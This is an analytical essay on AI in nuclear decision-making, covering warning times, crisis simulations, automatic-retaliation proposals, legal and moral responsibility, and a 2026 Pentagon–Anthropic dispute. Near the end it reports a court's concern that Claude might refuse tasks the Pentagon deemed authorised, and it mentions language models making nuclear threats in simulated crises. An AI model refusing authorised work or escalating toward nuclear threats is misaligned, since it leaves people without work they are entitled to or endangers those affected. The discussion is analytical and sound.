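AI saves five minutes in each attack. In the longer one, the president gets a third more time. In the shorter one, launching in time becomes possible, but only if he gives the order as soon as the briefing ends, without stopping to think. That might be worse than being unable to launch in time, which would force him to wait and see whether the attack is real.

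Even the five minutes that AI saves in the longer attack are less useful than they seem, because they all come before radar can confirm or contradict the satellite warning. A distant radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, say in the twelfth minute, and software cannot change that. The president's last chance to give the order is in the 25th minute, so he has 13 minutes after the radar reports, with or without AI. He could still use the extra time well, for example by calling the adversary's leader or asking what else might explain the warning. Pranay Vaddi, one of the former officials interviewed by ChinaTalk, thinks a few extra minutes would matter a lot.

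An adversary can also cancel the saved minutes with a faster missile. If it arrives in 25 minutes instead of 30, the president is back to 15 minutes for thinking. A government can lose the saved minutes even without a new missile if its officers, worried about the other side's faster software, start to treat the earliest possible launch as normal. Whether AI gives leaders more time therefore depends as much on procedure as on the software. A rule that no one may ask the president for a decision before the radar data has arrived would protect the saved minutes in a way that better software can't.

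### What people do with fifteen minutes

To study how people decide under this kind of pressure, the political scientist Sharon Weiner and the physicist Moritz Kütt built a virtual-reality simulation named after the "biscuit", the card with the president's codes. The participant plays the US president, learns of an apparent incoming attack and must choose a response with little time and incomplete information. According to *The Nuclear Biscuit*, from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, Weiner and Kütt collected their data between September and December 2021 from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. They had also shown the simulation to officials at the 2020 Munich Security Conference, where participants had 15 minutes to decide whether to launch land-based missiles before an attack destroyed them.

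Kütt says in The Guardian's *'15 minutes to save the world'* that most participants chose an escalatory option. In a seminar announcement from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, he and Weiner describe their work as one experiment and two controlled observations. They conclude that the results cast doubt on the assumption in US nuclear policy that a president would rationally weigh costs and consequences during an attack.

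The simulation is the closest anyone has come to observing this decision in public, but its participants are students and policy professionals rather than presidents, and their choices have no real consequences. A high rate of escalation would also not prove that the deadline caused it, because people might choose the same options with an hour to think. To find out how the extra minutes gained from AI affect decisions, researchers would have to give similar groups 10, 15 and 20 minutes and compare their choices.

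One of the project's backers, the campaign group Global Zero, wants to end launch on warning and phase out land-based intercontinental missiles. In Global Zero's *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR*, Weiner says the simulation is meant to raise awareness of the dangers of current policy as well as to study behaviour. These aims are a reason for other researchers to check the results. Weiner and Kütt (*Nuclear Biscuit*, 2025) deposited transcripts of participants' actions and the interviews afterwards, with public release set for December 2025.

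Extra time might also do little good if the list of options is badly made. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* (2025) describes a survey in which Weiner gave some people a list of nuclear options and others the same list with "don't launch" added. More people declined to launch when that option was listed. Many of them would otherwise have chosen the strike with the fewest deaths, which suggests that without the option they would have wanted to refuse but not thought of it.

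Paul Slovic, Daniel Post and colleagues found a related effect in a survey. Some people who refused a nuclear strike when it was the only alternative to doing nothing accepted a smaller strike when a much deadlier one was listed beside it. Post, a former nuclear strike adviser at STRATCOM, concludes that merely listing different options can make nuclear use more likely. This complicates the argument that AI would help by letting staff consider thirty options instead of three. If most of the added options are nuclear, the longer list will contain more strikes that look moderate by comparison. Weiner would require advisers always to present the choice not to launch, and to present it as prominently as the others.

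AI's speed hardly matters for decisions without a deadline. For these, Post suggests in NTI's *Risky Business* that procedures could require a president to consult the cabinet, military advisers and the National Security Council. He sees little benefit in leaving such decisions to one person.

### Horowitz on trust and second-strike forces

Horowitz doubts that AI will have a single, steady effect on the risk of nuclear war. He expects trust in a new technology to go through three stages. At first people believe it works better than it does, so they stop looking for its errors. After accidents and disappointments they trust it too little, even though it has improved. With experience, their trust comes to match its performance. As an example of too little trust, he cites leading Union generals in the American Civil War, who had their soldiers keep using familiar muzzle-loading rifles although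 better breech-loading and repeating ones were available.

For early warning, the first stage is the most dangerous, because officers may believe a false alarm. In the second stage, they may ignore software that has correctly identified an alarm as false. Horowitz thinks a little too much distrust might be useful in missile warning, to guard against automation bias. He also warns against comparing AI with a perfect human. In the Texas National Security Review interview *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, he points out that the officers who watch for missiles, like AI, have to train on simulated attacks.

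Horowitz argues that how much risk a government takes with AI should depend on its confidence in its second-strike capability. If a government is sure it can retaliate after any attack, it doesn't matter how fast the attack comes, and the government has no need for software that might launch by mistake. A government that fears losing its leaders or its missiles in the first minutes has much more reason to take that risk. Horowitz therefore worries less about the United States than about North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan.

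The behaviour of the two largest nuclear powers roughly fits this theory. In 2016 the head of US Air Force Global Strike Command said he liked having a crew on board the new B-21 bomber, especially for nuclear missions. Russia, which is weaker in conventional forces, has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. But Russia also has a very large arsenal and submarines. If its interest in automation counts as proof that it lacks confidence, the theory can explain any behaviour. Testing the theory would require evidence of how secure a government felt, gathered before anyone knew what it had done with AI.

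Horowitz names two possibilities that would count against his optimism. First, militaries may add many small pieces of AI, each fairly good, that interact in ways nobody tracks. Because no single decision would look reckless, even a government confident in its submarines could let this happen. Second, perhaps only the United States has a reliable second strike. Russia and China have worried for decades about an American first strike on their leadership, and if they still do, two of the three most powerful governments have a reason to gamble on automation.

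The pace of AI development is a problem for the three stages. Officers need time with a system to learn when to trust it, but developers now replace models within months. An officer who has learned when to trust last year's software may have to start again with this year's, and a military that keeps updating its systems might never reach the third stage. Leaders' wish for control may favour caution, because most of them want to keep a way out of a war for as long as possible.

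### The American case for a "dead hand"

A few strategists think a slow response is more dangerous than a machine's mistake. *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) argues that the United States built its nuclear command system when Soviet missiles would have come from deep inside Soviet territory, leaving enough time to react, and that Russian and Chinese modernisation is taking this time away. Hypersonic weapons manoeuvre at great speed, and stealthy cruise missiles might give almost no warning. The paper proposes that the United States may need an automated, AI-based system with responses decided in advance.

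The case for automatic retaliation is strongest when warning time is short and leaders are vulnerable. An adversary might be able to destroy Washington with cruise missiles that radar does not detect in time. If it believes that American forces would then wait for orders that never come, it has a reason to strike first in a crisis. Automatic retaliation removes this reason, because killing the president would no longer prevent a response. It could also make a president less likely to launch on an uncertain warning, because he could wait for radar to confirm the attack, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he were killed.

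*Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) described the proposal as giving AI control of the launch button. In a later War on the Rocks article, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, Lowther and McGiffin describe it more cautiously as an AI-enabled command system that would partly address the problem. They say nobody knows whether the existing system would let a president make a timely and accurate decision after a launch or a detonation. They also point to China's growing arsenal, Russia's threats over Ukraine and North Korea's expansion.

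It would be hard to show that such a machine is reliable enough. If a surprise attack and a mistaken launch would be equally bad, automation is worthwhile only if it lowers the yearly chance of an attack by more than it raises the yearly chance of a mistaken launch. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 a year and automation halves it. The machine must then average less than one mistaken launch in 2,000 years. By the rule of thumb used earlier for missile tracks, engineers would need about 6,000 years of faultless operation to establish this from experience. Simulated attacks would provide more evidence, but only about the kinds of attack the engineers had imagined.

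A country can also retaliate after its leader's death without having a machine decide. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan authorised others to order nuclear use in some circumstances. British prime ministers write sealed letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed. These arrangements have their own risks, such as a rogue or mistaken officer, but they leave the decision to a person, who can look for other evidence before acting. Chris McGuire, the other former official ChinaTalk interviewed, thinks the United States has planned so thoroughly for an attack on its leaders that automation would add a lot of risk for very little benefit.

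### What Perimeter did

The Soviet Union built the best-known system of this kind, called Perimeter or Dead Hand. Accounts of how it worked differ, but most agree on the following steps:

1. Someone in authority switched the system on, presumably during a crisis.
2. Sensors for radiation, ground tremors and air pressure looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If they found any, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership.
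4. If it got no response, authority to launch passed to officers of lower rank, in one account to an official in a protected bunker.
5. Special rockets flew over the country and broadcast the launch order to the surviving forces.

In this version a person still had to act after the leaders were dead, so Perimeter was only semi-automatic. It also used no AI. Horowitz describes it in the interview as closer to a radio-based set of "levers and pulleys". He notes that specialists disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Much of the evidence comes from interviews with former Soviet officers and engineers around the end of the Cold War. In 2011 the commander of Russia's land-based missile forces told a newspaper that Perimeter was still on duty, but outsiders can't tell how much of the original design remains.

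If these accounts are right, Perimeter was much less exposed to false alarms than a machine that launches on warning would be. The Moon, a training tape or a faulty chip could not have triggered it, because they don't shake the ground or release radiation. Its weak point was that a single event, such as a nuclear accident near a command centre, could satisfy two of its conditions by setting off the sensors and cutting communications.

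Perimeter's purpose is also disputed. The Soviet government kept it secret, which makes little sense if the aim was to frighten the United States. Nicholas Thompson reported in a 2009 *Wired* article that, according to a former Soviet official, it was meant partly to calm Soviet leaders. A leader unsure about a warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real.

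McGuire instead explains the Russian system by Moscow's lack of trust in its people to fire the weapons. Horowitz also thinks autocrats may use AI to reduce the number of soldiers they depend on. The difference matters because better-protected missiles and submarines would ease a fear of surprise attack but not a government's distrust of its own officers. The role of the officers in the bunker counts somewhat against McGuire's explanation, since a government that distrusted its soldiers would be unlikely to leave the last decision to a few of them.

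### An experiment with automated threats

Perimeter was built to respond to an attack, but a government could also use automation to coerce its opponents in a war it had started. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested how people in a threatened country would react. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Participants first read a vague warning from Vladimir Putin against using missiles or strike aircraft to help Estonia, then an explicit threat that Russia would launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one version Putin kept control of the launch, while in the other Russia's AI would launch automatically if its warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

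The first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the British public, and the second, in February 2024, surveyed about 1,060. In both, each person read only one version of the explicit threat. The third, in October 2024, surveyed 117 members of parliament (MPs), who read both versions in random order. Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence from the later two studies that had stated outright that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, because a real system might have an override.

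| Effect of automation, compared with the same threat under Putin's control | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | 0.6 points higher, not significant |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower (20% strongly opposed, against 11%) | Lower, not significant | About 9 points lower |
| Expected chance of a launch by mistake | Over 13 points higher | Higher | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

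In their 2026 essay, Schwartz and Horowitz put the gain in credibility among the public at over 13 points, a figure apparently taken from the second study. The result for MPs is harder to interpret, because automation made them more willing to back down even though they thought a nuclear strike about equally likely in both versions (38.5 and 39.1 per cent). Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, because nobody can bargain with it. MPs might also find it easier to justify backing down to voters if they could blame an unprecedented machine.

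These effects are modest. A nine-point difference among 117 MPs is ten or eleven people, and the difference on the full seven-point scale was 0.18. Making the threat explicit had a larger effect on the public than automating it did. In the first study, the share who thought a nuclear strike more likely than not rose from 35 per cent after the vague warning to 56 per cent after an explicit threat of either kind. Explicit threats also had a drawback for Russia, because they increased public support for higher British defence spending.

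The real effect of automation would probably be smaller still. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, but a real government would have to convince its enemies of this without showing them the code. If automated threats work, governments also have a reason to bluff about having such a system. But Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a target may back down without being certain, since even a fair chance that the system exists is alarming.

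### Throwing away the steering wheel

Threatening automatic retaliation resembles a tactic in the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees it in time, because only the other driver can then avoid the crash. Thomas Schelling used this idea to explain nuclear brinkmanship. A leader who threatens nuclear war can always change his mind, so his enemy may not believe him. His threat is more credible if a machine will launch even if he changes his mind.

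But the leader's ability to change his mind also lets him stop a mistaken launch. If officers would catch nine out of ten false reports of a NATO strike, removing the officers makes a mistaken launch ten times as likely. An override would restore the chance to correct the error, but it would also let Putin back down if NATO refused to give in. If NATO knew about the override, it would have less reason to give in, so designers can't make the threat fully credible while keeping the protection against false alarms.

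The risk of a mistaken launch can also weaken the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz think that fear of an accident may encourage the target to back down, but it could equally make the target less willing to do so, since a threat works only if the target expects to be safe when it complies. If Russia's machine might classify an ordinary patrol as an attack and launch even though Britain has stayed out of Estonia, Britain gains less by staying out. Britain might even decide to attack the system before it launches by mistake. The danger would be greater if both sides had such machines, since each could respond to the other's mistake before anyone had worked out what had happened.

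### Forces that can wait

Schwartz and Horowitz instead recommend responding to short warning times by building forces that can survive an attack. A country with missile submarines at sea does not need to launch in the 10-minute case. It can wait to see whether any warheads explode, then decide over the following hours. The deadline in the timeline exists only because some weapons might not survive, so removing that vulnerability gives leaders far more time than faster software could.

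Submarines that survive an attack can't retaliate if nobody is left to give the order or the order can't reach them. Adding more submarines doesn't address this part of Lowther and McGiffin's argument. Successors in different places, airborne command posts and several independent communication routes would address it while leaving the decision to a person. AI could help by rerouting messages, without having to judge whether an attack is real.

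AI might also undermine the remedy of a secure second strike by making hidden weapons easier to find. McGuire thinks that within five to ten years countries will no longer be able to count on hiding submarines hundreds of feet long, because software will need much less signal to find them. Vaddi doesn't think this is close, though he expects a contest between detection and concealment. Horowitz is more sceptical because tracking submarines would take enormous numbers of sensors with better batteries and communications. He adds that mobile launchers on land can move before a strike arrives. Vaddi also sees a political obstacle to the remedy, because the United States is unlikely to give up the means of finding and destroying other countries' weapons. It wants those countries to feel secure in their second strike, but it would want to be able to destroy their weapons if a nuclear war began.

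The countries with the most reason to fear a first strike, such as North Korea, are the least able to build quiet submarines that could survive one, and their rivals are unlikely to help them. Survivable forces would also do little to stop a government that wanted automation for blackmail instead of defence. For that case, Schwartz and Horowitz propose a binding ban, which they admit would be very hard to verify, and sanctions against any country caught building an automatic launch system. They also want NATO to practise its response to an automated threat before it receives one.

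## Whether moral and political responsibility can be shared with a machine

Many people would object to an automatic launch system even if engineers could prove that it never fired by mistake. Their objections usually mix three arguments: that machines judge moral and political matters badly (competence), that someone must be answerable for killing on such a scale (responsibility), and that the choice belongs to people with public authority (legitimacy). Better AI could answer the first argument, but not the other two.

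### Competence, responsibility and legitimacy

*AI In The Line Of Fire*, an article on nuclear targeting, opens with a fictional crisis in which an AI adviser named Prometheus recommends that the president explode a small nuclear weapon under the sea as a warning. It estimates a 73.7 per cent chance of deterring the adversary, a 14.2 per cent risk of escalation and no civilian deaths. The defence minister objects that Prometheus does not weigh the moral side of its advice.

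The minister's objection is about competence. He has reason to worry, since LLMs made nuclear threats in nearly all of the crises that King's College London simulated. But if a later version took account of the alarm in allied capitals and the damage to the norm against nuclear use, and its advice in hundreds of smaller crises had proved wiser than the cabinet's, he would have to drop the objection or find a different one.

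Better advice from a machine would not change who is responsible for a nuclear strike. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked whom we could fairly blame if an autonomous weapon committed an atrocity. The programmers may not have been able to foresee it, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing a machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Some reply that there is no gap, because whoever switched the weapon on is responsible, much as an owner is responsible for a dangerous dog. This is partly right, since a president who installed automatic retaliation would be answerable for installing it, but nobody would have decided, on the day, that the people of a particular city should die. Making the machine more accurate would not close this gap. Only a machine that could understand blame and had something to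 lose by it might close it.

Accountability matters even though a nuclear war might leave no courts to enforce it, because people who expect to answer for a decision take more care beforehand. In 1981 Roger Fisher, a Harvard expert on negotiation, suggested implanting the launch codes beside the heart of a volunteer, who would follow the president around with a butcher's knife. The president would have to kill the volunteer himself to get the codes before he could kill millions. Fisher reported that friends in the Pentagon were horrified, because this might distort the president's judgement and he might never push the button. An AI adviser could have the opposite effect. The RSIS commentary that proposed biasing models towards de-escalation also argues that people will feel less pressure about launching if AI has supported the decision. The prediction is plausible, but nobody has tested it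 on people with real launch duties.

Legitimacy is separate from both accuracy and accountability. A rogue general who launched missiles might be right about the facts and could stand trial afterwards, but he would have had no right to make the choice. The philosopher David Estlund argued in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing better than other people does not give anyone authority over them. By the same reasoning, Prometheus would have no right to make the choice, however wise it became.

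Public authority can be delegated, though. If Congress openly voted for automatic retaliation, the system would be at least as democratically legitimate as the present arrangement, which leaves the choice to one person. The legitimacy argument therefore allows automation only if people with authority choose the system, understand it and can revoke it.

| Argument | If the machine decides | If the machine advises | Could better AI answer it? |
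|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Bad judgement leads straight to action | A leader may follow bad advice or may catch it | Yes |
| Responsibility | Nobody chose this particular killing | The leader is answerable but may not feel so, and nobody can hold the adviser to account | No |
| Legitimacy | Nobody with public authority made the choice | Whoever set the system's values influences the choice without a mandate | No |

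*Machines Should Not Decide Who Dies in War*, published by the EPPC, a conservative American think tank, accepts AI assistance but rejects AI authorisation, which it argues would change who holds moral responsibility. Authorisation is a sensible place for a legal ban, but advice affects responsibility too. A general who recommends a strike knows that Congress may question him about it and that he may lose his career. If software replaces ten such advisers, the president is as answerable as before, but the decision no longer involves ten people who had their own reasons to be careful.

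### What the law of armed conflict requires

Three rules of the law of armed conflict apply to any attack. Distinction allows attackers to target only fighters and military objectives, never civilians as such. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to check their targets, choose methods that spare civilians where possible, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

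The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out these rules. The United States has not ratified it, and Britain and France maintain that its new rules do not cover nuclear weapons. But the United States accepts that the older customary principles apply, and its 2013 nuclear planning guidance required plans to respect distinction and proportionality.

Software could help with distinction and precaution. It could warn that a building on an old target list is now a school, or calculate how a smaller warhead or a different wind would change the fallout. Proportionality is harder. Suppose a program correctly estimates that a strike on a command bunker would kill 40,000 civilians and have a 60 per cent chance of ending the war a month sooner. The commander would then know the likely effects of the strike, but there is no common measure for weighing the deaths against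 ending the war a month sooner.

Experienced people disagree about how to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. In 2000 a committee reviewing NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the UN war crimes tribunal noted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would probably weigh them differently. In *Unreliable Protection* (2020), Daniel Statman and colleagues asked officers and academic experts about hypothetical attacks and found that they differed widely in how many civilian deaths they would accept. A program trained on these answers could learn the average answer, but it would be no more correct than the others.

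Some attacks are clearly disproportionate, such as destroying a city to kill a platoon. In less clear cases, lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. AI complicates this test because the commander's information may come from a system whose errors he cannot estimate. Chapa, who writes on the ethics of military AI, considers the link between this uncertainty and proportionality underexplored.

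The law is least settled on nuclear weapons themselves. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using them would generally break the law of armed conflict. It could not decide whether using them would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, in which a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this part, and the court's president cast the deciding vote. Developers therefore have no settled legal answer on which to train a model for that case.

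A state cannot pass the blame for a mistaken attack to its software. Ashley Deeks, a law professor, discusses such errors in a brief for Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025), a set of policy recommendations from an Australian research project. She thinks a state that used force because of an AI error would probably have broken international law, unless the mistake was honest and objectively reasonable, or the state had another recognised excuse. She adds that adversaries may forgive a human error more readily than a machine error, so states should hesitate to use systems that are not more accurate than people.

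### A refusal to calculate

Proportionality requires people to weigh lives against military advantage, but someone who holds the nuclear taboo rejects nuclear use without weighing the two. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued that after 1945 American leaders gradually came to see nuclear use as wrong in itself, not merely unwise. Some of them resented the taboo. At a meeting in 1953, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that it would somehow have to be destroyed.

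Philip Tetlock and colleagues showed in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000) how such a refusal works. They described a hospital director who could either save a boy's life or spend the money on other hospital needs. Participants thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he chose to save the boy.

Software that ranks options has to evaluate the use of nuclear weapons along with the alternatives. If its designers give any nuclear option a penalty of 1,000 points, the program will rank those options last until it finds a situation in which their benefits are worth 1,001, and it will examine thousands of situations. A person who holds the taboo against using nuclear weapons would not search for such a situation. An infinite penalty would always exclude nuclear weapons, but it would also make the program useless for planning nuclear retaliation. Designers could come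 closer to the taboo by leaving nuclear options out of ordinary crisis advice unless the president asks for them.

Governments that rely on deterrence already calculate nuclear use every day, so the refusal to calculate is far from complete. It matters mostly when a leader has to make the final choice. Some scholars also doubt that the refusal is based on morality. T. V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), puts more weight on leaders' concern for their country's reputation and the precedent they would set. If he is right, leaders have been calculating all along, and a program could at least try to consider reputation and precedent too. The long record of non-use fits both explanations.

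### The human record

Supporters of AI can reply that people have a poor record of ethical judgement in war. In a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could obey the laws of war better than soldiers, because they feel no fear, anger or wish for revenge.

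A survey published in 2017 by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino suggests that the public's commitment to the nuclear taboo is weak. They asked Americans to imagine a war in which Iran had attacked an American aircraft carrier and killed 2,403 people, the death toll at Pearl Harbor. The United States could march on Tehran, with 20,000 American soldiers expected to die, or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to force a surrender. About 56 per cent preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48 per cent preferred it when it would kill two million. In both versions, nearly 60 per cent said they would approve if the president ordered the strike.

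Later research partly supports this bleak picture. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino found considerable support for nuclear strikes in Britain, France and Israel as well, in *Kettles of Hawks* (2022). But the answers depend on what people are thinking about when they choose. When Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated a version of the Iran survey for *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), most respondents thought it wrong to target civilians, and support for the bombing fell when people considered the ethics and law first. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found in *Still Taboo?* (2021) that vivid descriptions of a nuclear strike's effects also reduced support.

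Experienced officials may be more cautious than the public. Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) examines American war games from 1958 to 1972, many of them with senior officials as players, and finds that the players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. These games also provide a rough human comparison for the LLM experiments, although the scenarios and rules differed.

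Refusing to use AI can also be a moral failure. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) considers a commander who rejects a more precise but less proven AI option in favor of a familiar human process that is slower or less discriminating. If more civilians die as a result, the commander has accepted avoidable harm to feel morally safe. Filler's example is about combat, but a leader who rejected well-tested warning software and then launched on a false alarm would be in a similar position.

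The human record weakens the competence argument much more than it weakens the other two. Voters who choose badly keep their right to choose, and a president with poor judgement is still answerable for what he does. A model would also not necessarily do better, since developers train models on the writing of the same people.

### Empathy and trust between leaders

Some scholars ask whether machines could improve people's judgement. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Crisis Decision-Making* (2024), by Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler, treats AI as a complement to human decision-making, not a substitute. Holmes and Wheeler want leaders to have "security dilemma sensibility", meaning openness to the possibility that an adversary is acting out of fear and that one's own actions helped cause that fear. An AI system could help by searching past and current data for patterns that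 analysts miss and, without anger or panic, suggesting several possible motives for a threatening move.

Holmes and Wheeler explore AI's role in nuclear decisions through thought experiments on the Cuban Missile Crisis and Able Archer, the NATO exercise that alarmed some Soviet officials in 1983. Before such an exercise, for example, software could describe how each step might look from Moscow. Planners could then change the steps that most resembled preparations for a real attack.

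"AI in Nuclear Decision-Making" argues that AI cannot replace trust between leaders, which often grows from meeting face to face, and warns that relying on it too much could make diplomacy impersonal. The paper also claims that AI lacks emotional intelligence, but this is a limit of competence that may not last, since LLMs can already describe another person's fears convincingly. The claim about trust is more durable. In 1962 Khrushchev relied on a secret promise that American missiles would leave Turkey. A program might have predicted that Kennedy would keep the promise, but only Kennedy could make it, because a promise needs someone the other side can blame for breaking it.

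In *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink*, Johnson expects a different result from newer systems that simulate an adversary's intentions and how a crisis could escalate. Leaders who see a vivid simulation of catastrophe may come to think it likely and consider fewer ways out. Nobody has tested whether such tools make leaders more or less willing to consider that an adversary is making threats out of fear. That may depend on whether the software offers several explanations or one convincing story.

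### Erskine on the decision to go to war

Toni Erskine, the political theorist who led the Australian project, thinks AI advice could weaken restraint in the use of force well before any machine has the power to start a war. In *Before Algorithmic Armageddon* (2024), she argues that existing systems already change how people deliberate and how they see themselves as responsible agents. She is referring to the restraint that comes from moral tradition and the UN Charter, which forbids force except in narrow cases such as self-defence.

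Erskine describes two risks. The first, "misplaced responsibility", is that leaders come to feel the system has taken on part of their responsibility. The system cannot bear blame, so no responsibility has actually been transferred, and nobody feels fully responsible. The second, "predicted permissibility", is that software makes a contested judgement look certain. Suppose a government may strike first only if an attack on it is imminent, and a program estimates an 83 per cent chance of attack within three days. Ministers who would otherwise have argued for hours about what the evidence meant may treat that figure as proof of imminence, which would make the war look permissible. If other governments do the same, the requirement of imminence will become easier to meet, even though they all still profess it.

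The illusion that AI is becoming human could make both risks worse. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, warn that leaders may mistake a fluent answer for a truthful and even ethically considered judgement. They insist that LLMs only predict the next symbol, and so always make things up, even when the result happens to be true. That claim understates what current models can do, but the argument about responsibility does not depend on it, because a model could reason better than any minister and still be unable to be held accountable for a war.

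Renic, another contributor to the project, thinks it is largely misplaced to hope that software can optimise judgements about whether a war has a reasonable prospect of success or how likely a limited use of force is to escalate. Although these questions seem well suited to software, he thinks war is too uncertain and leaders need a sense of its tragedy. In his brief, he compares a fully optimised decision process to the supply chains that broke down during the COVID-19 pandemic because they had no slack for the unexpected. He would deliberately keep some inefficiency so that people can improvise when the software fails.

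These arguments rest more on theory than on evidence. Experiments on automation bias make Erskine's account plausible, but nobody has measured whether AI advice makes leaders more willing to go to war. It could also make them less willing. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, people expressed too much certainty about Iraqi weapons, and software that displayed a low confidence estimate and other explanations might have helped those who had doubts.

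Erskine's modest remedies are to teach leaders that the outputs are guesses based on data, to state explicitly that leaders remain responsible, and to avoid designs that make software seem like a person. Bianca Baggiarini, also writing for the project, adds that technical transparency should not replace political transparency, because citizens may learn exactly how a model works and still not know why their government went to war.

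### Whose values a defence model should carry

Any model that advises on the use of force must give some weight to each consequence, as the two systems in the earlier example did when they drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence. The developer, the government or the law could set these weights. A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was partly about who should set them. The dispute concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the same question would arise in nuclear command.

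Anthropic barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. According to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), these limits were in both its contracts and the models' built-in safeguards. In February the Pentagon set a deadline for removing the limits.

According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the Pentagon held that it must be free to use technology it has bought for any lawful purpose, without a private vendor dictating how. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in either of the disputed uses, but that Anthropic's restrictions could endanger operations and troops (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This is a version of the legitimacy argument, since officials answer to an elected president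 and to laws passed by Congress, whereas nobody elected Anthropic. A limit that seems clear in a contract may also become unclear in a crisis, when nobody has time to consult the company's lawyers.

In *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he defended the limits by arguing that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values and that AI is not yet reliable enough to operate deadly weapons without ultimate human control, reasons DW also reports. The reliability concern is about competence, so better AI could resolve it. The surveillance concern, like the Pentagon's argument, is about legitimacy, because a government that watches all its citizens may weaken the democratic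 control that gives it authority.

When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a military supply chain risk. Courts have disagreed about these actions. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, although the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she also found the company had no backdoor access to models in national security systems.

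In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as reasoning that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but considered them irrelevant.

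Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former security officials supported the request, arguing that the ruling would discourage developers from building in safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request in November. Both rulings concern how a government may treat a supplier, and neither settles whose values a defence model should reflect.

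Developers know the most about where their models fail, but they have no public mandate, and their values can change. Erskine and Miller note that OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in 2024, while keeping a ban on weapons, and that Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons in 2025. A government has the mandate, but if its officials can reset a model's values by order, the model will not restrain them. The law binds both developers and governments, but it leaves much open, including how a model should weigh 40,000 deaths against a month of war.

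For nuclear advice, the best arrangement would probably combine all three. The law would set the minimum, elected officials would choose the remaining weights in writing, and legislators could inspect them. Developers would disclose the model's reliability and every limit they had built into it, and could refuse to sell it. Deeks already recommends that defence ministries use contracts to get a clear view of a system's data, training and limitations.

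This arrangement would not have prevented the dispute with Anthropic, because the Pentagon knew about the limits and rejected them. But a known refusal is easier to deal with than a hidden bias. Officers who know that a model will refuse a task can plan to do it another way. A president cannot correct for a hidden bias towards restraint or force in a model's advice, whether the developer or the defence ministry introduced it.
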